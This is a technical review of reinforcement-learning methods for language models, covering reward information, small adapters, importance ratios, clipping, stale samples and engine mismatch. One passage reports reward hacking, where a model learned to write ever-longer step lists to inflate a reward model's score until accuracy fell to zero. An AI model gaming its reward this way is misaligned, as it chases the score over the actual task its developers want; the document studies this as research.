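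The method reached GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster on two mathematics benchmarks and a chemistry test. It saves time only on updates, so that speedup would not carry over to long agent episodes. When generation takes 81.8% of the time and alternates with updates, eliminating update time entirely would speed up the run by only 22%.

Results like these are hard to compare. Gholipour and colleagues define efficiency as the resources needed to reach a given quality, which depend on how much each rollout uses and how many rollouts the system needs. They reviewed 80 methods and found reported gains on both measures for only 12.

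### Few bits, aimed at the task

Reinforcement learning can take a model from poor to good at a task within a few hundred steps, even though a verifier provides only one bit of information per attempt. One explanation is that counting bits ignores their relevance to the task. The verifier's bit is entirely about success, while predicting text requires learning spelling, phrasing, facts and names, most of which have no bearing on whether a proof is correct.

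*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this argument. With k rollouts per prompt, the useful information is at most k × H(p) bits. The responses themselves add none, because the model generated them from probabilities it already had. For example, if restating the problem at the start of a solution doesn't affect whether it succeeds, restatements are equally common among successes and failures, and their effect on the update cancels out over many samples. A model that learns by imitation has no failures to compare with, so it must learn the restatement along with the reasoning.

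*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a transformer trained from scratch to say whether a string of 50 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The model made little progress with next-token prediction alone. When training switched to a reward for correct answers, it improved rapidly and its responses grew longer.

A few bits are enough only if the wanted behaviour is already close to what the model does, which is why reinforcement learning works on strong pretrained models but would be a very poor way to teach English from scratch. The explanation also assumes that the reward measures the right thing. With a learned reward, the bits carry information about the reward model's score, so the features whose effects add up across samples instead of cancelling out are those that raise the score, including any the reward model overrates.

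### What very small adapters show

If reinforcement learning conveys little information, a model should need very few trainable parameters to store what it learns. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can test this. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small addition, the product BA of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. Their shared inner dimension is the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-1 addition has 8,192 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million.

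Schulman trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each. At one bit per rollout, the model could learn at most about 320,000 bits from the run, while a rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters. As expected, training the rank-1 adapter worked as well as training the whole network. In supervised training, by contrast, Thinking Machines Lab found that small adapters did worse than full training once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

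The same pattern appears in models trained without adapters. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that the rank-1 part of the weight change recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning.

Morris and colleagues trained an adapter far smaller than a rank-1 adapter. It starts from the dominant directions of each existing weight matrix, mixes them using fixed random matrices, and trains only the mixing coefficients, which many layers can share. Training just 13 numbers (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a version of Qwen2.5-7B from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. Supervised training with the same adapters reached 83% and 84%, respectively.

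That comparison supports the idea of well-aimed bits and also shows how loose the information ceiling can be. Three passes through 7,500 problems with four rollouts each could supply up to 90,000 bits of reward. The trained adapter holds 208 bits, so the total number of reward bits did not limit the result on this task.

Much of the 15-point gain may come from adapting to a particular prompt or answer format, because another table in the paper, drawn partly from earlier work, puts the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K. Harder tests give a better idea of the gain. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 40.3%, the version with 13 trained parameters 50.1%, and full fine-tuning 55.2%, so the 13 parameters achieved about two thirds of the full gain. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and Qwen's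 pretraining data may have included similar problems. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics.

They suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) tests whether length is enough by comparing reinforcement learning on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with ways of changing answer length without a reward, such as switching the prompt template, steering the model's internal activity and cutting answers short. After 100 steps, the trained models scored 7 to 14 points higher than the best of these methods at equal length. Reinforcement learning therefore taught something beyond length in that case, but the runs do not show whether 13 parameters could hold it.

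So far both accounts predict the same thing. The information account says small adapters suffice because the reward conveys few bits, and the other says they suffice because few bits are needed. A denser reward could separate them, since more bits per rollout should eventually require a larger adapter. Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford course report from 2026, tried this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and three kinds of reward:

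- one verdict on the final answer;
- a score for each reasoning step, from a reward model;
- a score for every token, based on how likely a larger model found it.

Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning with all three. Each run had only 1,600 rollouts, perhaps too few to fill even the smallest adapter, so the result is weak evidence against the capacity argument. The accuracy figures are more informative. The verdicts, at most 1,600 bits in all, raised accuracy from 37.5% to about 52%. The per-token scores carried far more information but raised it only to 43%, because they rewarded resemblance to the larger model and improved correctness only indirectly. Dense signals can still be very efficient. Gernitis cites an earlier report that per-token scores from a teacher model made training 50 to 100 times faster.

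### Information and change in behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a poor source of new facts because a pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit of information. Memorising a thousand random ten-digit telephone numbers takes about 33,000 bits, so learning them from verdicts would take at least 33,000 rollouts even if passes and fails were equally likely. In practice it would take far more, because a guess at ten digits would almost never be right. Imitation could teach the same numbers from a list of a thousand lines.

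Ord suspects that the shortage of information will make models narrower, so that they perform well on the tasks developers train for but gain fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere. The evidence is mixed. In experiments by Li and colleagues, ordinary GRPO on mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 22% to 41% on GPQA, a test of physics, chemistry and biology. But GPQA questions have four options, so a score of 22% is no better than guessing, and part of the gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected form. A model that had already learned to reason fell from 39% to 37% after the same kind of training.

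We can infer much less from the limit about how far behaviour can move. Suppose a model answers in French once in a thousand times, and training makes it always answer in French without otherwise changing its French answers. A small number of verdicts can settle this choice between two languages, yet it changes almost every response, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats per response. The reward only has to supply enough information to select the change, because the network's shared parameters spread it to prompts that never appeared in training.

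The size of the change also depends on choices unrelated to the reward, so runs that receive similar amounts of reward information can drift by very different amounts. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, trained three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on the same problems for 300 steps, varying the adapter's rank from 4 to 128. Accuracy stayed about the same, but drift was roughly ten times larger at ranks of 64 and above than at 16 and below. On one model, full fine-tuning drifted about ten times further than a rank-16 adapter. These were single runs at one fixed learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters work best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning, so some of the difference may come from step size rather than rank.

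A shortage of bits does not protect against a faulty reward either. The reward model in Gernitis's experiment scored each reasoning step for plausibility without seeing the correct answer, and the training algorithm added up the scores of all later steps, so writing more steps earned more credit. Accuracy first rose from 37.5% to about 48%. The model then wrote longer and longer solutions until it reached the length limit without giving an answer, and accuracy fell to zero. This happened at every adapter rank and with full fine-tuning, after about 80 training steps, or fewer than 1,300 rollouts.

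## Reusing samples from an older version of the model

A policy gradient is right on average only when its samples come from the current model, but few training systems meet that condition. Generation is most efficient in large batches, so a system typically produces enough rollouts for several updates and uses a part of them for each. Every update changes the model, so after the first one, the remaining samples come from an older version. In asynchronous systems, rollouts can already be several updates old when they reach the trainer. Using older samples cuts the time that hardware spends waiting, but it reduces the number of rollouts a run needs only if the run trains on each one more than once.

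### Correcting for the change in the model

Let π be the current model and π_old the version that generated the samples. With advantages in place of raw rewards, the gradient is

∇J = the sum, over all responses y, of π(y) × A(y) × ∇ ln π(y)

Samples from π_old would give these terms the wrong probabilities. Multiplying and dividing each term by π_old(y) fixes this:

∇J = the sum, over all y, of π_old(y) × w(y) × A(y) × ∇ ln π(y), where w(y) = π(y) / π_old(y)

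The gradient is now an average over the older model's responses, each weighted by its importance ratio w. This method, called importance sampling, is exact if the older model could produce every response the current model can.

In the earlier example with three responses, one update moved their probabilities from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to about 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. The older version gives the second response 20% of the time instead of 25%, so each appearance gets a weight of 1.25. It gives the first response 70% of the time instead of 65%, so each of those appearances gets a weight of about 0.9.

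Importance weights correct for changes in the model, but not for errors in the reward. They also can't add responses that the older model never gave. When training produces a new behavior, the reward model can't score it until the model generates another batch, so reusing old samples slows the feedback between the two.

### Why exact correction fails on long responses

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its importance ratio is the product of the token ratios:

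w(y) = w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ

Small changes therefore compound. Over 1,000 tokens, the product of the ratios is about 21,000 if each ratio is 1.01, and about 1 in 23,000 if each is 0.99.

The problem remains when some tokens become more likely and others less likely, as happens in practice. Suppose each token's ratio is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance. The weights then average exactly 1, as they should, but their squares average 1.01 per token, which compounds to about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. By a standard rule of thumb, it would take that many stale rollouts to match the accuracy of one fresh rollout. A typical rollout has a weight of about 0.007, and the average depends on rollouts with enormous weights that a batch will almost never contain.

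Most training software therefore weights each token's gradient by that token's ratio alone:

the sum, over tokens t, of wₜ × A × ∇ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This keeps the variance manageable but introduces bias. The exact formula multiplies every term by the whole product, which accounts for how likely the current model is to reach that point in the response and to continue in the same way. The token-level formula ignores both. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, prove that for a single response the two updates differ by at most

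|A| × (e^D − 1) × the summed lengths of the token gradients

where D is the sum of |ln wₜ| over the response. To keep the middle factor near 0.1 for a response of 1,000 tokens, the ratios would have to stay within about 0.01% of 1 on average. This is a worst case, and real errors partly cancel, but the theory gives no useful guarantee at the amounts of change that occur in training.

### Trust regions and PPO's clipping

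The token-level update is reliable only near the older model, so trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a 2015 predecessor of PPO, explicitly constrains how far the new model can move. It maximises the average of w × A while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies below a fixed limit. The trust region is the set of policies within that limit, where the approximation should still hold.

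PPO replaces the constraint with a simpler rule inside the objective. For one token, the objective is

min(w × A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. A common choice for ε is 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. The table shows the value of the objective and the effect of the update for advantages of +1 and −1.

| Advantage | Ratio 0.7 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.3 |
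|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7, raises the token's probability | 1.0, raises it | 1.2, no effect |
| −1 | −0.8, no effect | −1.0, lowers it | −1.3, lowers it |

Inside the range, the update is the ordinary one with weight w. Outside it, the effect depends on the sign of the advantage. If a token belongs to a good response and its probability has already risen by 30%, the objective caps the ratio at 1.2, so the gradient is zero and the token has no further effect. If the token's probability has instead fallen by 30%, the objective still depends on the ratio, and the update raises the probability again. For a bad response, PPO stops lowering a token's probability if it has already fallen by 30%, but keeps lowering it if it has risen by 30%.

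PPO ignores a token only when its probability has already moved too far and the update would push it further in the same direction. The weight therefore has no upper limit for tokens in bad responses. If such a token has become ten times as likely, its update is multiplied by ten.

Clipping is a looser constraint than TRPO's. A clipped token's probability can keep changing, because updates from other tokens alter the same parameters. The upper limit also restricts rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.1% reaches the limit at 0.12%, while a token at 90% can never reach it, because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 1.28, so a rare token's probability can rise slightly further before clipping applies.

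Clipping has no effect when the ratio is exactly 1, as it is for the first update on each fresh batch and for every update in a strictly on-policy run. A strictly on-policy run therefore has no trust region, even if its software uses PPO's objective. Clipping also does not limit how far a model moves over a whole run, because each new batch resets the comparison to the latest version of the model.

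### Other ways to control the ratio

Li and colleagues describe the main alternatives as different weights on the same token gradient. The table shows the weight each one gives to a token that has become three times more likely in a good response, and to a token that has become ten times less likely in a bad response.

| Method | Weight | Good response, ratio 3 | Bad response, ratio 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
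| Plain token ratio | w | 3 | 0.1 |
| PPO clipping, 0.8 to 1.2 | w, or 0 once the token has moved too far | 0 | 0 |
| Truncation at 2 | min(w, 2) | 2 | 0.1 |
| Truncation to 0.2–5 | w, moved to the nearest limit | 3 | 0.2 |
| Masking outside 0.5–5 | w inside the range, 0 outside | 3 | 0 |
| GSPO | (w₁ × … × wₙ)^(1/n), with clipping | Same for every token | Same for every token |

Truncated importance sampling caps the weight at a constant C. This limits the variance but biases the update, because tokens that have become much more likely count for less than they should. CISPO applies the same idea with a cap of 1 + ε and treats the capped weight as a constant when computing the gradient. Unlike PPO's clipping, truncation never removes a token from the update, so repeated updates can keep moving a token's probability in the same direction.

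Masking sets a token's weight to zero when the two models disagree too much. The clipping rule in SAO, the single-rollout method for agents, does this. DPPO-TV compares the models' probabilities for every possible next token and masks the position if half the sum of the absolute differences exceeds a threshold. This detects changes that may not show up in the sampled token's ratio. Masking removes the largest weights, but it also excludes the positions where the models differ most, which may include what the model most needs to learn.

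GSPO, short for group sequence policy optimisation, gives all the tokens in a response one ratio, the geometric mean of their individual ratios. A response with a ratio of 1.01 on every token gets 1.01 at any length, whereas multiplying the ratios would give about 21,000 at 1,000 tokens. This greatly reduces the variance, but it introduces bias because the geometric mean is not the true importance ratio. GSPO then clips whole responses. Li and colleagues used a range of 0.9997 to 1.0004, which allows the total probability of a 1,000-token response to fall by about 26% or rise by about 49%.

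The paper's own method, selective importance sampling (SIS), avoids weighting most tokens. At each position it finds M, the largest ratio among the older model's ten or more most likely tokens, and accepts the sampled token with probability w/M, where w is that token's ratio. Accepted tokens follow almost the same distribution as fresh samples, so SIS gives them a weight of 1, while rejected tokens keep their ratio. SIS is not entirely free of bias, though the paper presents it that way, because removing the accepted tokens changes the distribution of the rejected ones, and their original ratios no longer correct them exactly.

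The team compared these methods on Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, with four updates per batch. Average scores on four mathematics tests were 49.1% for GRPO with ordinary clipping, 49.5% for DPPO-TV, 51.2% for DAPO, 52.4% for GSPO, 54.4% for CISPO and 55.1% for SIS combined with DAPO. The GRPO run also had a small KL penalty that the DAPO and GSPO runs lacked, so the ratio wasn't the only difference. Still, CISPO's lead of more than five points over GRPO suggests that ordinary clipping discards useful information.

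### Asynchronous training and the limits developers set

In asynchronous training, finished rollouts go into a queue. The trainer takes a batch from the queue, updates the model and sends the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts. A rollout's staleness depends on how long it took to generate and how long it waited in the queue, so the longest episodes tend to be the most stale.

New weights can also arrive in the middle of an episode. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the Institute of Foundation Models on a family of open models, describes a system that interrupts the episode at the current model call, preserves the state of the tools and the workspace, and resumes with the new weights. One rollout can therefore contain text from several versions of the model. The system computes each token's ratio against the version that generated that token.

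The developers trained separate experts for five domains from their 375-billion-parameter model and merged them. Some experts used one-step asynchronous training, in which generation pauses at the end of each batch and no rollout is more than one update old. For agent tasks, generation never paused, and the trainer dropped a rollout if any of its tokens was more than five updates old. The developers capped the importance ratio at 2.0. The age limit probably removes long episodes more often than short ones, which could bias training towards tasks that finish quickly.

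Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a 314-billion-parameter model, sets a stricter limit of one update. The trainer discards older rollouts and waits if it doesn't have enough recent ones. It truncates importance weights to between 0.2 and 5.0 and also uses PPO-style clipping with a range of 0.8 to 1.28. When new weights arrive, the generators pause briefly and then continue unfinished responses. They keep the cache that the old weights computed for the text so far, so the rest of the response isn't sampled exactly from either version. For a later stage, in which one model learns from several specialists, the developers masked out tokens with ratios outside 0.5 to 5.0.

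In both systems, the ratio must also account for small differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it. These differences are a separate cause of instability.

### How stale the samples can be

Controlled experiments suggest that models can tolerate much more staleness than these limits allow. In a second test on Qwen3-8B-Base, Li and colleagues varied how many updates they made per batch while keeping the total number of updates at 1,600. The table shows the average scores on the same four mathematics tests.

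| Method | 4 updates per batch | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.1% | 49.1% | 48.6% |
| DAPO | 51.2% | 51.5% | 48.8% |
| GSPO | 52.4% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| DAPO with SIS | 55.1% | 53.4% | 52.9% |

Every method lost accuracy between 4 and 16 updates, consistent with the team's conclusion that staleness reduces accuracy for all of them. However, GRPO lost only half a point, and neither GRPO nor DAPO lost any accuracy between 4 and 8. The advantages of DAPO and GSPO over GRPO almost disappeared at 16. SIS held up better with DAPO, and it still accepted at least 80% of tokens at 16 updates.

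Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested far staler samples. They trained five models on mathematics problems for 4,096 updates each. Standard GRPO generated a new batch every four updates, or 1,024 times. The high-staleness runs generated one every 1,024 updates, or four times, with the same total number of rollouts. The comparison included M2PO, an earlier method for very stale data, which masks the tokens that contribute most to the variance of the ratios. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests.

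| Model | GRPO, new batch every 4 updates | GRPO, every 1,024 | M2PO, every 1,024 | Mu-GRPO, every 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 18.3% | 21.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 28.1% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 46.8% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 50.1% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 67.8% | 68.6% |

With the usual clipping range, training on very stale samples lowered GRPO's scores by 4.0 to 9.1 points. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the team examined the cause, learning slowed but the run didn't collapse. Clipping removed more and more tokens from the updates as the model moved away from the version that had generated the batch. Widening the range to between 0 and 5 restored fast early progress, but the run collapsed partway through.

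Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to responses with below-average rewards. Over many updates on the same stale batch, training kept lowering the probabilities of these responses until some tokens had ratios below a tiny threshold, such as 0.0001. Masking those tokens alone didn't prevent the collapse, but masking the tokens after them did. The product formula explains why. If one token has a ratio of 0.0001, the current model almost never reaches the text after it, so the correct weight for every later token includes that factor. The token-level formula omits it, so a later token whose own ratio is 1 gets a weight about 10,000 times too large.

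Their method, Mu-GRPO, keeps the wide range but drops any below-average response that contains such a token. It matched or beat standard GRPO on four of the five models and made training 1.53 times faster on average. Training time fell most, from 58.2 to 25.9 hours, on Qwen3-Base-8B, the only model that lost accuracy. On most models, M2PO was better than standard GRPO or almost as accurate, but it saved less time than Mu-GRPO and was slower than standard GRPO on two models. All of these scores come from the checkpoint in each run that did best on the same tests, so they could hide a decline late in training.

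Mu-GRPO gave similar results on programming problems, where it scored 38.6% against 39.3% for GRPO and cut training time from 98.9 to 45.7 hours. In an asynchronous system on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 47.7% with samples up to 1,024 updates old, against 47.9% for standard GRPO with samples up to 4 updates old. The trainer spent 0.6% of its time waiting for samples, against 24.2% with standard GRPO.

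The team also varied how often Mu-GRPO generated a new batch for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The average score was 47.3% with a new batch every 512 updates, 48.0% with one every 1,024 and 46.1% with one every 2,048. A run that generated only one batch, from the starting policy, reached 45.7%, only 1.6 points below standard GRPO. On these problems, much of what the model learned didn't depend on training on its newest responses.

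Developers of large models may stop at one or five updates partly because some updates change a model more than others. The search expert in *K2-Horizon* had a peak learning rate of 0.00001, ten times the rate that Li and colleagues used, so each of its updates could move the model much further. Response length also differs. Tian and colleagues used contexts of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, whereas the agents in *K2-Horizon* worked with contexts of around 100,000 tokens, so small changes could compound over more tokens. A failed run is also far more expensive at 375 billion parameters than at the 8 billion or fewer that Tian and colleagues used.

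These staleness experiments all used verifiers. With a learned reward and only four batches, the reward model would score responses from just four versions of the policy. Developers could check for new habits and retrain the reward model before each batch, but any mistake in a batch's scores would affect 1,024 updates before they could see its effects in fresh responses.

### Removing the weight or the clipping

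In PPO and GRPO, the importance ratio both weights each token's update and determines which tokens to clip. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, removed one function at a time. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with two updates per batch on Countdown, where the model combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. In GRPO, setting every weight to 1 had almost no effect, but removing the clipping made training unstable. Removing the weights was also harmless in DAPO, GSPO and Dr. GRPO.

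It makes sense that the weights mattered little here. With two updates per batch, the ratio is exactly 1 for the first update, and the two models differ by only one update at the second. Zhang and colleagues expect the weights to matter more with staler data.

Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, is an exception to their result on clipping. After 300 steps, its reward was 0.73 without clipping and 0.74 with it. The team attributes this to Dr. GRPO's smaller updates. If so, the need for a trust region depends on how large the updates are.

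GRPO was less stable when trained only on fresh samples than when it reused stale ones. With one update per batch, it improved at first, then moved far from the reference policy and collapsed within 800 steps. With 8 or 16 updates per batch it remained stable, though its final reward was lower at 16 (0.66 after 800 steps) than at 8 (0.72 after 400). Fresh samples avoid the bias of stale ones, but they also keep the probability ratio between the current and sampling policies at 1, so clipping has no effect. With a KL penalty (coefficient 0.001), the on-policy run still collapsed, and its reward fell to zero at around step 900.

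As a replacement, Zhang and colleagues propose likelihood-gated policy optimisation (LGPO), which needs no ratio. It skips every response whose tokens have an average probability above about 0.86 under the current model. The reasoning starts from the cost of changing one probability p by a small amount δ, which in KL divergence is at least about

δ² / (2p(1 − p))

The same change counts about 25 times as much at a probability of 99% as at 50%, so updates on very confident responses could move the policy the most. LGPO stayed stable with 1, 2, 8 and 16 updates per batch. It was also faster than GRPO, taking 2.85 hours instead of 3.37 for one pass through about 7,500 training examples, because it doesn't have to recompute the older model's probabilities.

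When the team skipped the same share of responses at random, training collapsed within 100 steps, so it matters which responses are skipped. The team calls the rule a trust region, which stretches the term because the rule measures the model's confidence, not how far the model has moved. The rule may work mainly by limiting penalties. Of the tokens it skipped, 45% came from below-average responses and only 6% from above-average ones, while the rest had an advantage of zero. When the team restored the penalties by skipping only confident responses with positive advantages, training collapsed. Tian and colleagues also traced instability to below-average responses, although their samples were up to 1,024 updates old.

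Other results don't support the claim that training needs clipping. When Li and colleagues removed it from GRPO on Qwen3-8B-Base, the average score fell only from 49.1% to 48.1%. Removing the ratio as well, so that every token had a weight of 1, lowered the score to 47.3%. *K2-Horizon* also uses an objective without PPO-style clipping or a KL penalty. It relies on capped importance weights, the five-update age limit and a cap on the overall size of each gradient.

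Run length may explain part of the disagreement. The search and tool-use experts in *K2-Horizon* trained for about 40 and 100 steps, while a method with neither a ratio nor clipping took 120 to 180 steps to collapse in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Run length can't explain the result on Qwen3-8B-Base, which trained for 1,600 updates. The small KL penalty in that run probably doesn't explain it either, since a penalty of the same size failed to prevent the collapse on Countdown. The remaining differences include the model, the task and the batch size, and no experiment has yet varied them one at a time.

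## Why training runs collapse

GRPO collapsed on Countdown even when it trained only on fresh samples, so stale samples are not the only cause of collapse. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) describes similar failures at ByteDance, where a team trained Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems with tools. The team made four GRPO runs with 1,024 rollouts per step, some with one update per batch and some with four. In each run, the model learned steadily for a while, then the gradient suddenly exploded and the model failed. The usual fixes didn't help, and because the runs with one update per batch failed too, the team began to suspect the software underneath the algorithm.

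### How one bad update leads to the next

When a model learns by imitation, its training examples don't depend on how well it is doing. If one update damages it, the next batch still contains good examples, which help it recover. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, so an update that damages it can also make the next batch worse.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, and answers each problem eight times. About 99% of these groups of eight answers contain the mix of successes and failures that training needs. If a bad update cuts the success rate to 5%, only 34% of groups contain a mix, and most of those have a single success. This makes the next gradient estimate much noisier and more likely to do further damage. If the success rate reaches zero, the rewards no longer provide a signal for recovery.

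Longer responses can also contribute to collapse. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems. Around step 100, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to more than 3,000 within a few steps. Accuracy kept rising until about step 300 and then collapsed. The gradient had been growing, although it should shrink as a model masters its training problems, so the team concluded that an increasing share of it was noise.

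### One model, two engines

Most training systems use two programs, called engines, that load the same weights. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates text quickly, and a training engine such as FSDP or Megatron computes gradients. Each step goes as follows:

1. The inference engine computes the probabilities of the next token, samples one, and repeats this until the response is complete.
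2. The training engine processes the finished response in parallel and computes its own probability for every token.
3. The update uses the training engine's probabilities, but the response came from the inference engine's.

If the sampler and the trainer assign different probabilities to the same tokens, the samples come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* points out that this training–inference mismatch makes training that looks on-policy off-policy, even when both use identical weights.

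The differences begin with rounding. In BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1.003, which rounds back to 1, and adding another 0.003 gives 1 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.006, which rounds up to 1.0078. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order in which its terms are added, and the two engines use different orders because each speeds up the arithmetic with its own code.

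Batching has a similar effect. An inference engine may split up its sums differently depending on how many responses it is processing at once, so the same text can receive slightly different probabilities.

With the same weights, the training and inference engines give most tokens nearly the same probability, but they differ widely on a few. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B in which the inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training engine gave the highest probability, 56%, to a colon and a line break.

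Mixture-of-experts models are more vulnerable to rounding errors. In each layer, a small network called a router scores many subnetworks (the experts) and activates only the few highest-scoring ones. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a rounding error can switch one for the other, which may substantially change the layer's output. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the training and inference engines on answers to 2,048 mathematics problems. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10% of routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

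The KL divergence between the two engines was about 0.0015 nats per token for this model, compared with 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, which has no experts. Over a 10,000-token response, these values add up to about 15 and 6 nats. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) adds that staleness also changes the routing, so the two problems compound.

PPO's clipping often does not account for the mismatch between the training engine's probabilities and the sampling engine's. In many systems, the importance ratio compares the training engine's current probability with its own earlier one. For the first update on a batch, that ratio is exactly 1, however much the two engines' probabilities differ.

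### The same run without the mismatch

To isolate the effect, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose token probabilities match the training engine's to the last bit. It uses the same model code and always adds numbers in the same order. The paper compares VeXact with vLLM in otherwise identical experiments, using REINFORCE with one update per batch.

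With vLLM, Qwen3-30B-A3B improved at first but declined after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, it kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. A 1.7-billion-parameter model without experts was also much more stable with VeXact. Since the engine was the only difference, the mismatch alone can make a run collapse.

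The next experiments used GRPO with four updates per batch on the smaller model and compared two common ways to get the older model's probabilities for the importance ratio. When the training engine recomputed them, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. When the system kept the probabilities from the inference engine, the reward fell to about 0.4. With VeXact, the reward stayed at around 0.93. VeXact also did better in repeats with other random seeds and with a Llama model.

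The two methods failed for different reasons. Recomputation uses the wrong sampling probabilities, which distorted the updates differently for above-average and below-average responses. Keeping the inference engine's probabilities fixes that error, but the gradient is still computed from the training engine's version of the model. In a separate check over the first ten steps of training, 17.3% of tokens became less likely when their advantage was positive or more likely when it was negative, compared with none under VeXact.

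The team then tested corrections for the mismatch that use the ratio of the training engine's probability for each token to the inference engine's, with both engines running the same weights. Discarding responses in which these ratios were too far from 1 recovered part of the lost reward. Discarding responses based on how much the model had changed since generating them worked less well. The best version also capped the ratio for individual tokens, and its reward stayed close to VeXact's. Corrections can recover most of the loss, at least for a small model on mathematics. However, they discard some useful responses, and developers have to find the thresholds by trial and error if they have no mismatch-free run for comparison.

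The experiments also show that comparing the two engines directly is more informative than watching the usual KL estimates or the gradient size. When the training engine recomputed the probabilities, the KL estimates compared that engine with itself. They stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling, and the gradient size jumped even later. In one of Ma and colleagues' failed runs, the two engines' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens by the time of the collapse. In their stable runs, the share stayed below 0.01%.

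### Effective sample size

Another warning sign is how unevenly the importance weights are spread. Given weights w₁ to w_B for a batch of B rollouts, the effective sample size is

ESS = (w₁ + … + w_B)² / (w₁² + … + w_B²)

If eight rollouts each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size (ESS) is 8²/8 = 8. If one has a weight of 9 and the other seven have a weight of 1, the ESS is 16²/88, or about 2.9, so the gradient estimate is about as noisy as one from three equally weighted rollouts.

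Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, tracked the effective sample size (ESS) while training Qwen2.5-7B asynchronously on competition mathematics. They used samples up to ten updates old and weighted each response by its full importance ratio, capped at 8. The ESS declined and then collapsed. After that, the KL divergence between the sampling model and the current model rose sharply, and accuracy dropped sharply. The same sequence occurred with a smaller model on school word problems.

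This order of events makes the ESS a useful warning sign, but it doesn't prove that uneven weights cause the collapse. The ESS also falls when an earlier bad update has moved the model away from its samples. A stronger test is whether intervening when the ESS falls prevents the collapse.

The team's method, variance-controlled policy optimisation (VCPO), does this by multiplying the learning rate by

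√(current ESS / normal ESS)

where the normal value comes from a batch of fresh samples. In the example with eight rollouts, a fall from 8 to 2.9 would reduce the learning rate by 40%. VCPO also changes the baseline, giving more influence to rollouts with large weights and large gradients because they contribute most of the noise. The table compares it with training that alternates between generation and updates, using Qwen2.5-7B.

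| Task | Maximum staleness with VCPO | Alternating | VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 updates | 38.4%, 143 GPU hours | 41.9%, 90 GPU hours |
| MATH-500 | 10 updates | 72.0%, 134 GPU hours | 71.6%, 93 GPU hours |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 updates | 26.7%, 420 GPU hours | 27.8%, 169 GPU hours |

Asynchronous generation saves the time, and VCPO makes it safe to use. In a stress test, training remained stable with samples up to 128 updates old. A fixed learning rate ten times lower also made training more stable, but the model learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy. This suggests that reducing the step size only when samples are unreliable is better than always taking small steps.

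The mismatch can lower the effective sample size (ESS) even when no rollouts are stale. In the tool-use task, the ESS was normally only 55% of the batch size, so 2,048 fresh rollouts counted as about 1,100.

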